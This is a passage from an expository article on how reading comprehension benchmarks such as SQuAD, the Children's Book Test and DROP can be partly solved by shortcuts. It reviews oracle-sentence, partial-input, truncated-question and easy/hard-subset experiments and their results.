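One of the team's examples shows how this can happen. The question asks which theory states that slow geological processes have occurred throughout the Earth's history and still do. The oracle sentence reports that a book promoted "the doctrine of uniformitarianism", and the next sentence explains what "this theory" states. Someone who reads only the oracle sentence can't tell that uniformitarianism concerns slow processes. But it is the only theory in the sentence, so a reader who knows that the answer is there will pick it. Cutting the passage to that sentence also removes catastrophism, a rival theory that appears two sentences later.

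The oracle sentence already supplies the context part of the context/type heuristic that Weissenborn and colleagues described. The model only has to find a phrase of the right type, and it has fewer to choose from because about four fifths of the passage is gone. Unlike in an ordinary partial-input baseline, the experimenters used the reference answer to choose the sentence, so the model's input contains information that no real reader would have. The oracle-sentence scores therefore probably overstate how often one sentence is enough to answer a question.

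### Finding the sentence

A working system has to find the right sentence itself. The simplest method Min's team tried was TF-IDF, which ranks sentences by the words and short phrases they share with the question and gives more weight to rare ones. It ranked the right sentence first for 81.2% of SQuAD questions. Sugawara and colleagues used an even cruder method, counting shared words, and the sentence most similar to the question contained the answer for 76.3% of SQuAD questions.

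Min's team then trained a neural network, the sentence selector, to do better. It handles each sentence separately, in three steps:

1. It converts the words of the sentence and the question into vectors (lists of numbers), and adds to each sentence word a blend of the question words most related to it.
2. It compares every word of the sentence with a summary of the question and keeps the strongest matches.
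3. It turns these matches into a score for whether the sentence answers the question.

The question-answering model then reads either the top-scoring sentences or every sentence above a threshold, so that some questions get more text than others.

The basic selector ranked the right sentence first 85.8% of the time. Starting it from the weights of a network that had already learned to answer from oracle sentences raised this to 90.0%. The team also marked an oracle sentence in the training data as a wrong choice whenever the question-answering model could not get a single word of the answer from it, which brought the selector to 91.2%. Chen and Durrett (2019), in *Understanding Dataset Design Choices for Multi-hop Reasoning*, got 88.0% on SQuAD with another model that scores each sentence separately. When the team put the scores on a common scale across each passage and applied the threshold,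 the selector chose an average of 1.9 sentences per question and included the right one 99.3% of the time.

NewsQA was much harder, since its articles average 20 sentences. TF-IDF ranked the right sentence first for only 49.8% of questions, and the trained selector did so for 70.9%. Word overlap works well on SQuAD partly because its passages are short, which leaves few other sentences to choose from.

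Replacing the oracle sentence with the selector's first choice lowered F1 on SQuAD by 5.9 points for DCN+ and 5.6 for S-Reader. This comparison shows the value of knowing where the answer lies better than the comparison with full passages does, because the model reads one sentence in both cases. When the selector could choose a variable number of sentences, DCN+ scored 80.6, which was 2.5 points below its score on full passages, while S-Reader lost 0.1. Apparently S-Reader, the weaker network, had been getting little from the rest of the passage, or the selector made up for some of its own mistakes. On TriviaQA, reading five selected sentences per question gave an F1 of 59.5, compared with 59.6 for a system that read 69 sentences.

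Distracting sentences easily mislead the sentence selector. When Min's team ran DCN+ on Jia and Liang's AddSent passages, it scored 52.6 F1 with the full passage, 59.7 with the selector's first choice and 84.2 with the oracle sentence. The oracle score is high, as expected, because the oracle sentence excludes the distractor by construction. Min's team had trained the selector specifically to judge whether a sentence answers the question, but it still often chose one that merely resembled the question. Ordinary SQuAD passages rarely contain such a sentence, so this weakness has little effect on standard test scores.

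Tran and Kretchmar (2023), in *Single-Sentence Reader*, tried a stricter version of one-sentence reading with six later models. Their system rewrites each sentence so that it makes sense alone, for example by replacing "The game" with "Super Bowl 50". It then answers the question from each sentence and keeps the answer with the highest confidence. They trained it only on questions with answers in the first sentence of the passage, plus mismatched questions that taught it when to give no answer. On development questions with answers in later sentences, it averaged 73.4 F1, compared with 89.8 for models trained normally on full passages. Without the mismatched questions it averaged only 50.8, because its confidence was then no guide to which sentence had the best answer.

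The unusual training set and errors in the rewriting also contribute to the 16-point gap, so it doesn't measure how many questions need several sentences. Some failures do come from lost context. For example, one question asks how much it cost to build the stadium where Super Bowl 50 took place. In the passage, the league "awarded the game to Levi's Stadium", and the price, $1.2 billion, appears in the next sentence.

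### Breadth and depth

SQuAD questions usually require a system to consider very little of the passage, so a high score is weak evidence that it can connect one sentence with another. If 12% of questions need several sentences, a system that failed all of them could still reach 88% exact match, well above the human score of 82.3% on the leaderboard. The top entry of July 2021 scored 90.6%, so it must have answered some of them correctly if the hidden test set has the same mix. But it may have done so by choosing the only phrase of the right type, as DCN+ apparently did.

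As with CNN/Daily Mail, this result does not make one-sentence questions shortcuts, because understanding one sentence is still reading and SQuAD did not require questions to span several. The same result would be much more damaging for a multi-hop benchmark.

A SQuAD question that can be answered from one sentence may still require careful reading. One sentence says that Denver's defence sacked the quarterback Cam Newton seven times and forced him into three turnovers, including a fumble, and the question is how many times it forced him into turnovers. DCN+ got this wrong even when given only that sentence. Rajpurkar and colleagues found that all 192 questions they examined differed from the passage in wording or grammar. The grammatical structure differed in 64.1%, and 33.3% depended on recognising synonyms. Their statistical model did worse the more the question's grammar differed from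 that of the sentence containing the answer, while people did equally well throughout.

Trischler and colleagues, however, classed 39.8% of SQuAD questions as word matching, which a keyword search could do well on. The two findings are compatible, because a question can rearrange a sentence and still keep its most distinctive words. One of the 192 questions asks "What Shakespeare scholar is currently on the faculty?" The passage has a long list of current faculty that includes "Shakespeare scholar David Bevington". A system could answer from that one sentence either by working through the grammar of the list or by taking the name that follows "Shakespeare scholar".

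## Models given only the question or only the passage

Question-only and passage-only baselines remove part of the input without using the answer to decide what to remove. By contrast, an experimenter must know the answer to cut a SQuAD passage down to the right sentence, a change that doesn't lower models' performance. Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University ran both baselines on five reading comprehension datasets in 2018, after similar tests on images and sentence pairs had given striking results.

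### Blind answers about pictures and sentence pairs

Visual question answering is the task of answering a question about a picture. The people who wrote the questions for its best-known dataset, VQA, could see the pictures and tended to ask about things in them. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that a program could score 87% on questions beginning "Do you see a" by always answering "yes". "Tennis" was the right answer to 41% of questions beginning "What sport is". On the whole dataset, a model given only the questions scored 48.2%, compared with 60.4% for the best model that also had the pictures and 27.4% for a program that always gave the most common answer.

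For each question, Goyal's team then asked workers to find a similar picture with a different answer. Without retraining, the question-only model scored 6.8 points lower on this balanced dataset and the best full model scored 6.1 points lower. Because the drops were so similar, the full model had probably been relying on many of the same patterns as the question-only model.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues ran the equivalent test on natural language inference in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). To build the SNLI dataset, crowd workers read a premise sentence and wrote three hypotheses: one that must be true if the premise is, one that might be true and one that cannot be. A simple classifier that read only the hypothesis chose the right label 67.0% of the time, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. The workers' wording contained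 clues to the labels. They often contradicted a premise by adding "no" or "nobody", or by saying that someone was asleep, and they wrote true hypotheses by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with a general one such as "animal". *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also do well on hypotheses written by language models.

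Gururangan and colleagues concluded that leading models relied heavily on such cues. The best of the three they retested correctly labeled 93.4% of the examples that the classifier had solved, but only 72.7% of the others. But the examples the classifier got wrong may simply be harder. Srikanth and Rudinger later tested a full model's use of the premise directly by rewriting 300 SNLI premises so that the label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. The model's accuracy was between 76% and 90% for five of the six kinds of label change, and 42% for the sixth, from "might be true" to "must be true". So the model used the premise most of the time, even though it was trained on a dataset with many cues in the hypotheses.

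### Kaushik and Lipton's experiment

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?* (2018), Kaushik and Lipton complained that many papers on reading comprehension did not report how well a model could do while ignoring the question or the passage. They tested SQuAD, CNN and three other datasets:

- Who-did-What uses pairs of news articles about the same events. The question is the first sentence of one article with a person's name removed, and the passage is the other article. Each question has 3.5 candidate names on average. The builders had already removed some questions to defeat simple strategies, such as choosing the name that occurs most often.
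- The Children's Book Test, by Hill, Bordes and colleagues (2015), in *The Goldilocks Principle*, uses runs of 21 sentences from children's books. The first 20 are the passage, and the question is the last one with a word removed. There are ten candidate answers, and separate sets of questions remove names, common nouns, verbs and prepositions.
- bAbI is a collection of 20 artificial tasks. A program writes the short stories and questions from templates, with a vocabulary of about 150 words.

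Kaushik and Lipton left the design of each model alone and corrupted the data instead:

1. For the passage-only test, they gave each passage a random question but kept the original answer.
2. For the question-only test, they randomised the passage.
3. If the model had to choose its answer from the passage, they made a new passage out of random words and scattered the candidate answers among them. For SQuAD, the scattered phrases were the answers to all the relevant questions.

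They used three models. They ran a key-value memory network on bAbI and the Children's Book Test. It stores the passage as a list of entries, compares the question with every entry, and adds a blend of the best matches to its representation of the question. It repeats this process three times. They ran the Gated Attention Reader on CNN, Who-did-What, and the name and noun questions of the Children's Book Test. It goes over the passage several times, refining its representation of each word, and then gives each candidate answer a probability. For SQuAD they used QANet, which marks the start and end of an answer span and was among the strongest systems on the SQuAD leaderboard at the time.

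The table gives accuracy in percent, except for the two SQuAD rows. It covers six of the 20 bAbI tasks. The chance scores for CNN and Who-did-What are estimates from the average number of candidate answers, and those for SQuAD are the scores Rajpurkar and colleagues reported for random phrases.

| Dataset | Model | Chance | Full input | Question only | Passage only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | Gated Attention Reader | 4 | 77.8 | 25.6 | 38.3 |
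| Who-did-What | Gated Attention Reader | 29 | 67.0 | 41.8 | 52.2 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Gated Attention Reader | 10 | 74.9 | 50.6 | 40.8 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Gated Attention Reader | 10 | 70.7 | 54.0 | 36.7 |
| Children's Book Test, names | Memory network | 10 | 35.0 | 29.1 | 24.1 |
| Children's Book Test, nouns | Memory network | 10 | 37.6 | 32.4 | 24.4 |
| Children's Book Test, verbs | Memory network | 10 | 52.5 | 55.7 | 36.0 |
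| Children's Book Test, prepositions | Memory network | 10 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 30.1 |
| bAbI task 2 | Memory network | varies | 100 | 17 | 86 |
| bAbI task 3 | Memory network | varies | 39 | 22 | 60 |
| bAbI task 7 | Memory network | varies | 94 | 48 | 85 |
| bAbI task 13 | Memory network | varies | 94 | 18 | 94 |
| bAbI task 18 | Memory network | varies | 93 | 91 | 53 |
| bAbI task 20 | Memory network | varies | 100 | 70 | 100 |
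| SQuAD, F1 | QANet | 4.3 | 79.1 | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| SQuAD, exact match | QANet | 1.3 | 70.7 | 0.6 | 10.9 |

The results are most damaging for bAbI. On tasks 13 and 20, the memory network did as well without the right question as with it, so a high score on either task doesn't show that a model understood the question. On task 18, which asks yes/no questions about the relative sizes of objects, the model scored 91% with the question alone and 93% with the full input, probably because it could memorise which of a few recurring objects were bigger.

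On Who-did-What, the passage-only model came within 15 points of the full model. Kaushik and Lipton suspected that their models had memorised facts about particular people, since this dataset keeps real names. CNN replaces names with numbered markers, and the best partial-input model there was 39.5 points behind the full model. The passage-only model scored 38.3% on CNN, only a little better than the 33.2% that Hill and colleagues list for always choosing the story's most frequent entity. Kaushik and Lipton judged CNN the most carefully designed of the fill-in-the-blank datasets they tested, despite the labelling errors that Chen and colleagues had found in it.

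On the Children's Book Test, the question-only Gated Attention Reader correctly filled in 50.6% of the missing names. Kaushik and Lipton noted that this beats 16 of the 19 results that Hill and colleagues had published. The other three were two human scores and one machine result. Some of the apparent progress on this test may therefore have come from getting better at guessing a word from its own sentence. The story still helps with names. The full Gated Attention Reader scored 24 points higher than the question-only one, and Hill and colleagues found that people scored 52.0% without the story and 81.6% with it.

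### Comparisons with weak models

A model with both inputs can learn to ignore one of them, so it should do at least as well as a partial-input model of the same design. When it does worse, something has usually gone wrong in training, and we can learn little about the dataset from the comparison. A partial-input model beat its full-input counterpart on three question sets in the table: bAbI task 3 and the verb and preposition questions of the Children's Book Test. The full-input model did poorly on all three.

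Kaushik and Lipton listed four bAbI tasks on which a memory network given only the passage matched one given the full input. On two of these, the full model did poorly, so matching it did not mean matching a model that could do the task. It scored 48% on task 16 and 39% on task 3, where the passage-only model scored 60%. The 60% is still evidence that many of the answers do not depend on the question. Kaushik and Lipton also reported that their memory network reached 100% on seven of the 20 tasks, while earlier ones had done so on 12.

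On verbs and prepositions, the memory network scored slightly higher with only the question (55.7% and 56.9%) than with both the question and the passage. Three years earlier, Hill and colleagues had tested an ordinary language model that read only the sentence with the gap, and it scored 81.3% on verbs and 80.2% on prepositions. They had said that the wider story hardly matters for these two sets. Kaushik and Lipton's results agree with this but add little.

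Kaushik and Lipton make a separate, even weaker claim about the Children's Book Test. They found that a memory network that stored each sentence as one entry did about as well with only the last of the 20 sentences as with all of them.

| Missing word | All 20 sentences | Last sentence only | A stronger model with all 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | 22.6 | 22.8 | 74.9 (Gated Attention Reader) |
| Noun | 31.6 | 24.8 | 70.7 (Gated Attention Reader) |
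| Verb | 48.8 | 45.0 | 81.8 (Hill and colleagues' language model) |
| Preposition | 34.1 | 37.9 | 79.1 (Hill and colleagues' language model) |

On names, this network did worse than a program that chooses the candidate occurring most often in the story, which scores 33.5%. Hill and colleagues had already called networks that store whole sentences "quite poor in general". The result shows that one poor network made no use of the other 19 sentences, but a better one may need them. Even this network lost seven points on nouns without them. The wording also became stronger before publication. In a preprint's abstract, Kaushik and Lipton wrote that only the last sentence is needed for "comparably accurate" prediction, while in the conference proceedings they wrote "accurate prediction".

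### SQuAD's low scores

Kaushik and Lipton called SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task because QANet scored 79.1 F1 with the full input and only 4.0 and 14.8 with one part of it. Later accounts often leave this out. In *DROP*, Dua, Wang and colleagues (2019) cited their paper, along with Gururangan's, to support the claim that popular datasets such as SQuAD are prone to exploitable flaws. The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits Kaushik and Lipton with surpassing state-of-the-art models on various datasets using only part of the input. Their partial-input models beat many older published results, but they beat full-input versions of the same models only where those versions scored poorly.

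Still, SQuAD's low scores reflect the limits of QANet and the use of random words at least as much as they reflect SQuAD's questions. The question-only model, QANet, had to copy its answer from a string of random words that also contained the answers to all the questions about the original passage. Its F1 of 4.0 is no better than choosing a random phrase from a real passage. SQuAD has 4.6 questions per paragraph on average, so a model that recognised the planted answers and picked one at random would be right about one time in five. QANet was right 0.6% of the time, which suggests that it could not distinguish the answers from the filler. A model that could write its own answer might have done better, as large language models now do without a passage.

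Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, repeated the question-only test with twelve newer models and a different kind of filler. They replaced each passage with an unrelated one from the dataset and inserted the right answer at a random place in it. On SQuAD 2.0, the models scored between 93.5 and 98.5 with this filler, compared with 70.8 to 89.6 with the proper passage. Elazar and colleagues suggested that the models used general knowledge and a sense of what fits grammatically. The models may also have found the answer because it did not fit the surrounding text. The question-only score on SQuAD can therefore be almost anything from 0 to 100, depending on what replaces the passage.

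A passage-only model gives the same answer to every question about a paragraph. SQuAD has an average of 4.6 questions per paragraph, so if they all have different answers, the model's exact match cannot go much above 22%. QANet scored 10.9%, half of that. Apparently SQuAD's question writers often asked about the same kinds of phrase, which a model can learn to spot without reading the question. The Children's Book Test has one question per passage and so has no such ceiling, which makes it misleading to compare the two datasets' passage-only scores directly.

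Elazar and colleagues also tested whether full-input models ignore the passage. They trained models normally, replaced the passage with an unrelated one and measured how often the models correctly changed their answer to "no answer". On SQuAD 2.0, the models did so at least 97.6% of the time. On the inference dataset MultiNLI, where hypothesis-only models also beat chance comfortably, the rate was between 46.9% and 81.8%. So a strong partial-input score doesn't predict whether a full-input model ignores the rest of its input. But the test is easy for reading comprehension, because a model can reject an unrelated passage based only on how few words it shares with the question.

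### Shortcuts that need both the question and the passage

Feng and colleagues mention the favourable verdict on SQuAD as an example of reading too much into a low partial-input score. One of their datasets replaces the first sentence with the label. Its obvious weakness is that a model given only the first sentence would expose the trick, so they built another dataset whose trick no partial-input model can expose.

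They begin with pairs of sentences from SNLI and add a meaningless code word to each sentence. The premise gets A, C or E, and the hypothesis gets B, D or F. The two code words together determine the label:

| | Hypothesis has B | Hypothesis has D | Hypothesis has F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise has A | must be true | might be true | cannot be true |
| Premise has C | cannot be true | must be true | might be true |
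| Premise has E | might be true | cannot be true | must be true |

Each code word appears once with every label, so no code word predicts the label by itself. In the extreme version, the dataset contains only these nine combinations. A premise-only model and a hypothesis-only model both score 33%, while a model given both parts can score 100% by memorising the table, without understanding any English.

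Real datasets have milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues trained BERT on SNLI hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. Adding only the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which corrected about 15% of the hypothesis-only model's errors. In one example, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the added word is "camera". The model correctly answered that the hypothesis cannot be true, apparently because people in the training examples who face a camera are usually smiling. Accuracy with the full input was 88.3%, so this pattern explains only a small part of the gap between the hypothesis-only and full-input models. Feng and colleagues showed that such patterns exist but did not estimate how common they are.

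Weissenborn and colleagues described a much larger example in SQuAD, the context/type heuristic. It chooses a phrase in the passage that fits the type of answer the question asks for and is near words from the question, so a model given only the question or only the passage cannot use it. A model that followed the heuristic almost literally scored 56.2 F1 on SQuAD. Kaushik and Lipton's low scores are therefore good evidence that SQuAD questions cannot be answered from the passage alone, weaker evidence that they cannot be answered from the question alone, and no evidence that answering them takes careful reading.

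### Partial-input scores for later datasets

Kaushik and Lipton urged dataset creators to report question-only and passage-only scores. They suspected that creators had an incentive not to, since unfavourable results might make a paper less likely to be accepted. At least three teams published such scores in 2019. The table compares one model's F1 with and without the part that each team withheld.

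| Dataset | Model | Part withheld | F1 without it | F1 with full input | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | QANet | Passage | 8.6 | 28.4 | 96.4 |
| DROP | QANet | Question | 2.3 | 28.4 | 96.4 |
| Quoref | BERT | Question | 29.3 | 66.4 | 93.4 |
| ROPES | RoBERTa (large) | Background text | 60.4 | 61.1 | 89.0 |

DROP's 96,567 questions require operations such as adding, counting or sorting facts from a paragraph. Two thirds of the answers are numbers, many of which a system has to calculate. Dua and colleagues' partial-input models used QANet, which can only copy spans of text, so they could not have answered many of the questions even if the questions had contained clues to the answers. Their low scores therefore do not necessarily show the "relatively small biases" that Dua and colleagues hoped they did.

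Two years later, Al-Negheimish, Madhyastha and Russo (2021), in *Numerical reasoning in machine reading comprehension tasks*, found a shortcut that the average had hidden. They tested six published DROP models with irrelevant passages, without retraining, and the models still scored between 10 and 17 F1 on 6,848 numerical questions. Most of the remaining correct answers were to comparison questions such as "which group is larger: households or people?" With the proper passages, Dua's own model, NAQANet, had correctly answered 635 of the 998 comparison questions, and it still got at least 95% of those right with irrelevant ones. Guessing between two options would have kept only about half, so NAQANet was giving nearly the same answers whatever the passage contained. Another model, NumNet+, kept at most 28%, so the models did not all depend on the shortcut, although it was available to all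 of them.

Quoref's questions are supposed to require working out which expressions in a paragraph refer to the same person or thing. In *Quoref* (2019), Dasigi, Liu and colleagues found that their passage-only model almost always named the entity that the paragraph mentioned most often. They took its fairly low score as a sign that a large majority of the questions need the intended reasoning. By Feng's argument, a low score does not show this. Their error analysis also gives a reason for doubt, since the answer was the paragraph's first or most frequent entity in 51% of the questions that the full BERT model got right, but in only 12% of those it got wrong. *Coreference Reasoning in Machine Reading Comprehension* (2020) later reported that leading Quoref models did considerably worse on a new test set with fewer such biases.

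ROPES tests whether a system can apply what it reads in a background text to a described situation. *Reasoning Over Paragraph Effects in Situations* (2019), which introduced the benchmark, also reports results for models retrained without the background text. On the test set, the larger model lost only 0.7 points of F1 and the smaller one gained 0.6. The larger model lost 15 points on the development set, so it did learn to use the background text for some questions. But its test score of 61.1 is poor evidence that it could apply what it had read, because a model trained without the background text did almost as well.

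## Answering from the first words of the question, or from scrambled text

The context/type heuristic uses only the word in a question that gives the type of answer and a few distinctive words to look for in the passage. A model that relies on it should still be able to answer if the question is shortened or the passage is scrambled. In 2018, Sugawara and colleagues shortened the questions in twelve datasets. Later teams also scrambled the passages and used stronger models.

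### The first words

One example uses a SQuAD passage about the 2015 film *Spectre*. According to the passage, hackers targeted Sony Pictures in November 2014 and released details of confidential e-mails. When asked "When did hackers get into the Sony Pictures e-mail system?", a version of BiDAF answered "November 2014". It gave the same answer when the question was cut to "When". The passage contains no other date.

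To see how common this is, the team trained models on complete questions, then tested them on only the first one, two or four tokens (words or punctuation marks) of each. They used BiDAF for the extractive datasets and the Gated Attention Reader for the multiple-choice ones. The table gives F1 for the first four rows and accuracy for the others.

| Dataset | Chance | Full question | First four tokens | First two | First one |
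|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | near 0 | 77.2 | 44.6 | 25.0 | 14.9 |
| NewsQA | near 0 | 56.4 | 44.4 | 30.3 | 23.8 |
| TriviaQA | near 0 | 49.3 | 25.0 | 18.5 | 12.5 |
| QAngaroo | not given | 49.3 | 49.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| MCTest (children's stories) | 25 | 34.3 | 36.1 | 33.9 | 34.9 |
| RACE (English exams) | 25 | 42.7 | 38.4 | 37.7 | 36.4 |
| MCScript (everyday situations) | 50 | 75.5 | 73.7 | 71.1 | 70.9 |
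| ARC Easy (science exams) | 25 | 43.9 | 38.8 | 37.0 | 35.3 |
| ARC Challenge (science exams) | 25 | 30.1 | 30.6 | 29.0 | 28.6 |

BiDAF kept 58% of its F1 on SQuAD when given only the first four tokens of each question, about a third of the average question, which has 11.8 tokens. When given only the first two, it scored an F1 of at least 0.5 on 22.4% of the questions, which the researchers took as a sign that it had found the right place in the passage.

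The one-token score of 14.9 is almost the same as the 14.8 that QANet scored with no usable question, so it is not clear evidence that the question word alone is useful, though the two figures come from different models and set-ups. A year later, *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets* (Sugawara, Inui and colleagues, 2019) made a direct comparison by testing BERT-large, the bigger version of BERT, on SQuAD. The model scored 15.2 when given only the question words ("who", "when", "how" and so on) and 12.0 when given an empty question, so the question words added about three points. "When" narrows the choice of answers a good deal, but "what" hardly narrows it, so the Sony question is not typical.

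QAngaroo's questions are database entries with a blank, such as "country_of_citizenship Henry VI of England", and the first token names the relation. BiDAF's score fell only 1.8 points when it was given just that token. For citizenship questions, it had apparently learned to pick a likely country from the text and ignore the person. Its score with the full question was only 49.3, so a better model might still use the name.

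The multiple-choice scores also barely fall, but for a different reason. The model still sees the passage and the options, and it can prefer an option that the passage mentions. The comparison on MCTest is uninformative anyway, because the model scored less than ten points above chance even with the full question. BERT-large provides a better comparison. It scored 87.8% on MCTest with the full input, 64.1% with only the question words and 61.6% with no question, so the question words added only 2.5 points.

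Sen and Saffari (2020), in *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?*, ran a similar test with a smaller BERT on five datasets. The five include Natural Questions, which pairs real Google searches with Wikipedia paragraphs, and QuAC, in which one crowd worker questions another about an article. The last column shows the F1 of a program that returns the first entity in the passage that fits the question word, such as the first person for "who" and the first date for "when".

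| Dataset | Full question | First half | First word | No question | First fitting entity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.6 | 36.4 | 22.8 | 49.5 | 30.0 |
| Natural Questions | 73.5 | 61.4 | 50.3 | 32.7 | 35.9 |
| NewsQA | 60.1 | 43.6 | 26.3 | 13.4 | 11.3 |
| TriviaQA | 58.7 | 45.8 | 31.8 | 30.4 | 25.2 |
| QuAC | 33.3 | 25.2 | 22.4 | 20.2 | 17.2 |

The first word added 18 points on Natural Questions and 13 on NewsQA, but only one or two on TriviaQA and QuAC. Natural Questions has the shortest passages of the five, 96 words on average, and a short passage is more likely to contain only one date or one person.

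On SQuAD 2.0, a model scores higher with no question than with half of one because half of the questions in its evaluation set are unanswerable. Given an empty question, BERT-large answered "no answer" every time and scored 50.1. The 49.5 in the table probably reflects the same behaviour. All five datasets in this experiment contain some unanswerable questions, so none of the no-question scores measures only how well a model can find answers in the passage without the question.

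Results like these date back to research on visual question answering. *Analyzing the Behavior of Visual Question Answering Models* (2016) reports that one model reached 68% of its final accuracy after reading half of each question. Al-Negheimish and colleagues later cut DROP's numerical questions, which average 12 words, to their first five words. Most of their models kept about a third of their correct answers.

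### Questions reduced to one or two words

The first words of a question are an arbitrary choice. Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, instead searched for the shortest question that leaves a model's answer unchanged. Their procedure, input reduction, works as follows:

1. Estimate, for each word of the question, how much the model's confidence in its answer would fall if the word were missing.
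2. Delete the word that matters least. To find the shortest result, the procedure also explores deleting any of the five least important words.
3. Repeat, and stop when any further deletion would change the answer.

For the DrQA reader on SQuAD, the reduced questions averaged 2.27 words. In one passage, Tesla takes money that John Jacob Astor IV had invested in a lighting system and spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. When the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" was reduced to "did", the model still answered correctly, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91.

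People did poorly on the reduced questions. Feng's team gave crowd workers 200 SQuAD questions that the model had answered correctly, with one group seeing the originals and another the reduced versions. The first group's F1 was 80.6 and the second's was 31.7. When workers had to choose between a reduced question and one of the same length with words deleted at random, they preferred the reduced one only 53.7% of the time.

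The search keeps whichever words preserve the model's answer, so its results do not show that two words are enough to answer a SQuAD question. BiDAF scored only 25.0 F1 when given the first two tokens of the question, which were not chosen by a search. The search results are evidence about the model's confidence, which should fall when the question stops making sense.

Another example comes closer to showing a reading failure. A passage says that the Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University, and the question is "Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl?" The procedure first deleted "Broncos", the only word that distinguishes the two places, and the model still answered Stanford with about 90% confidence. The model may not have used the team's name even in the full question. Changing "Broncos" to "Panthers" and checking whether the answer changes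 would test this.

Feng's team blamed the training method more than the dataset, because ordinary training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. They trained the model further with an extra objective that rewarded it for spreading its probability over many answers when given a reduced question. Afterwards the reduced questions averaged 4.97 words, and the reduction of the Tesla question stopped at "spend Astor money on?" Humans scored an F1 of 51.6 on the new reduced questions. The model's accuracy on ordinary questions hardly changed, from 77.4 to 78.0, so its benchmark score did not depend on how it had handled one-word questions.

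Mudrakarta, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Did the Model Understand the Question?*, measured how much each word contributed to the answers of models for images, tables and text, and found that the models often neglected important question terms. Sen and Saffari negated every question in their five datasets, as in "Who wasn't the Norse leader", and checked whether the models still gave the old answer. On Natural Questions, F1 against the old answers was 68.9, compared with 73.5 for the original questions. The SQuAD 2.0 model scored 2.0, where lower is better, but it had probably learned to abstain whenever it saw "n't", because 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" are unanswerable.

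### The sentence most like the question

Sugawara's 2018 study also tested the other half of the heuristic, matching words between the question and the passage. The team reduced words to their stems, ignored common words such as "the", and counted how many question words appeared in each sentence. On SQuAD, BiDAF scored 80.6 F1 on questions whose answers were in the sentence with the most matches and 66.4 on the rest.

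| Dataset | Sentences per passage | Answer in the most similar sentence | F1 on those questions | F1 on the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 5.2 | 76.3% | 80.6 | 66.4 |
| SQuAD with AddSent distractors | 5.8 | 65.7% | 58.2 | 35.5 |
| NewsQA | 30.3 | 46.3% | 59.7 | 53.5 |
| TriviaQA | 28.5 | 20.5% | 65.1 | 45.2 |

The 14-point gap on SQuAD is a sign that word overlap helps BiDAF. But if BiDAF had only picked the sentence that shares the most words with the question, it would have scored close to zero, not 66.4, on the questions whose answers lie elsewhere. It must have done something more, such as giving rare words more weight, recognising synonyms or looking for the right type of answer. Some of the gap may also not come from a shortcut, since a question that shares few words with its answer sentence is harder for any reader.

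### Easy and hard subsets

Sugawara and colleagues then combined the two tests. They called a question hard if BiDAF scored zero when given only the question's first two tokens and the answer was also outside the sentence most similar to the question, and easy otherwise. Hard questions make up 15.7% of SQuAD, and BiDAF's F1 on them was 45.2, 32 points lower than on the whole set. They concluded that researchers may have overestimated their systems.

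Much of this fall is built into the definition. The hard subset excludes every question on which BiDAF had any success with two tokens, and the same model is then tested on the rest. BiDAF will tend to fail both times on questions that are difficult for it for any reason, such as a rare name or an answer with unclear boundaries. The effect is strong on the multiple-choice datasets, where the Gated Attention Reader scored below chance on all five hard subsets. On MCTest it scored 4.3%, while random guessing gives 25%. Poor reading cannot explain a score that low, which results from selecting questions that the model got wrong. On QAngaroo, where the two-token and full-question models behave almost identically, F1 fell from 49.3 to 2.6.

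The published SQuAD figures are also inconsistent. All the hard questions belong to the 23.7% whose answers lie outside the most similar sentence, and that group averages 66.4. The other 8.0% of questions in the group cannot score more than 100 each. The hard ones must therefore average at least

- (23.7 × 66.4 − 8.0 × 100) ÷ 15.7 = 49.3

and not 45.2. The discrepancy is only four points, but the 14-point gap between similar and dissimilar sentences is the safer number, because it does not depend on the model's own failures.

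Later researchers divided questions by whether a shortcut works on them, without first looking for the model's failures. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, did this for five known shortcuts, including choosing an answer close to question words and choosing an entity that fits the question. When they trained RoBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, on SQuAD, its accuracy was on average only about 3% lower on questions where a shortcut fails, compared with about 15% lower when they trained it on TriviaQA. The other models they tested relied on these shortcuts more. They note that SQuAD remains the default training set for most of the popular question-answering models on Hugging Face.

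### What the hard questions require

A question might be hard because it demands more reasoning or because it is badly written. To find out, Sugawara's team read 30 easy and 30 hard questions from each of the twelve datasets, 720 in all, without knowing which were which. They set aside questions that the passage did not answer, that had several defensible answers, or that had only one candidate answer of the right type. They then labelled each remaining question with the least demanding skill that would be enough to answer it.

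| SQuAD questions | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, out of 30 | 22 | 23 |
| Word matching is enough | 13 | 5 |
| Paraphrasing needed | 4 | 6 |
| Outside knowledge needed | 5 | 11 |
| Mathematics or logic needed | 0 | 1 |
| Several sentences needed (counted separately) | 5 | 4 |

Hard SQuAD questions were less often answerable by word matching than easy ones, and this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The difference in how often they needed outside knowledge may be due to chance. Word matching was more common among easy questions in ten of the twelve datasets, and outside knowledge was more common among hard questions in ten of the twelve. Hard questions also needed information from several sentences more often in ten datasets, but not in SQuAD.

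BiDAF's scores correlated only weakly with the labels, at 0.27 for the word-matching label and −0.29 for the knowledge label. Judging by the squared correlation, the need for outside knowledge accounts for about 8% of the variation in scores. The team found no such pattern for the Gated Attention Reader.

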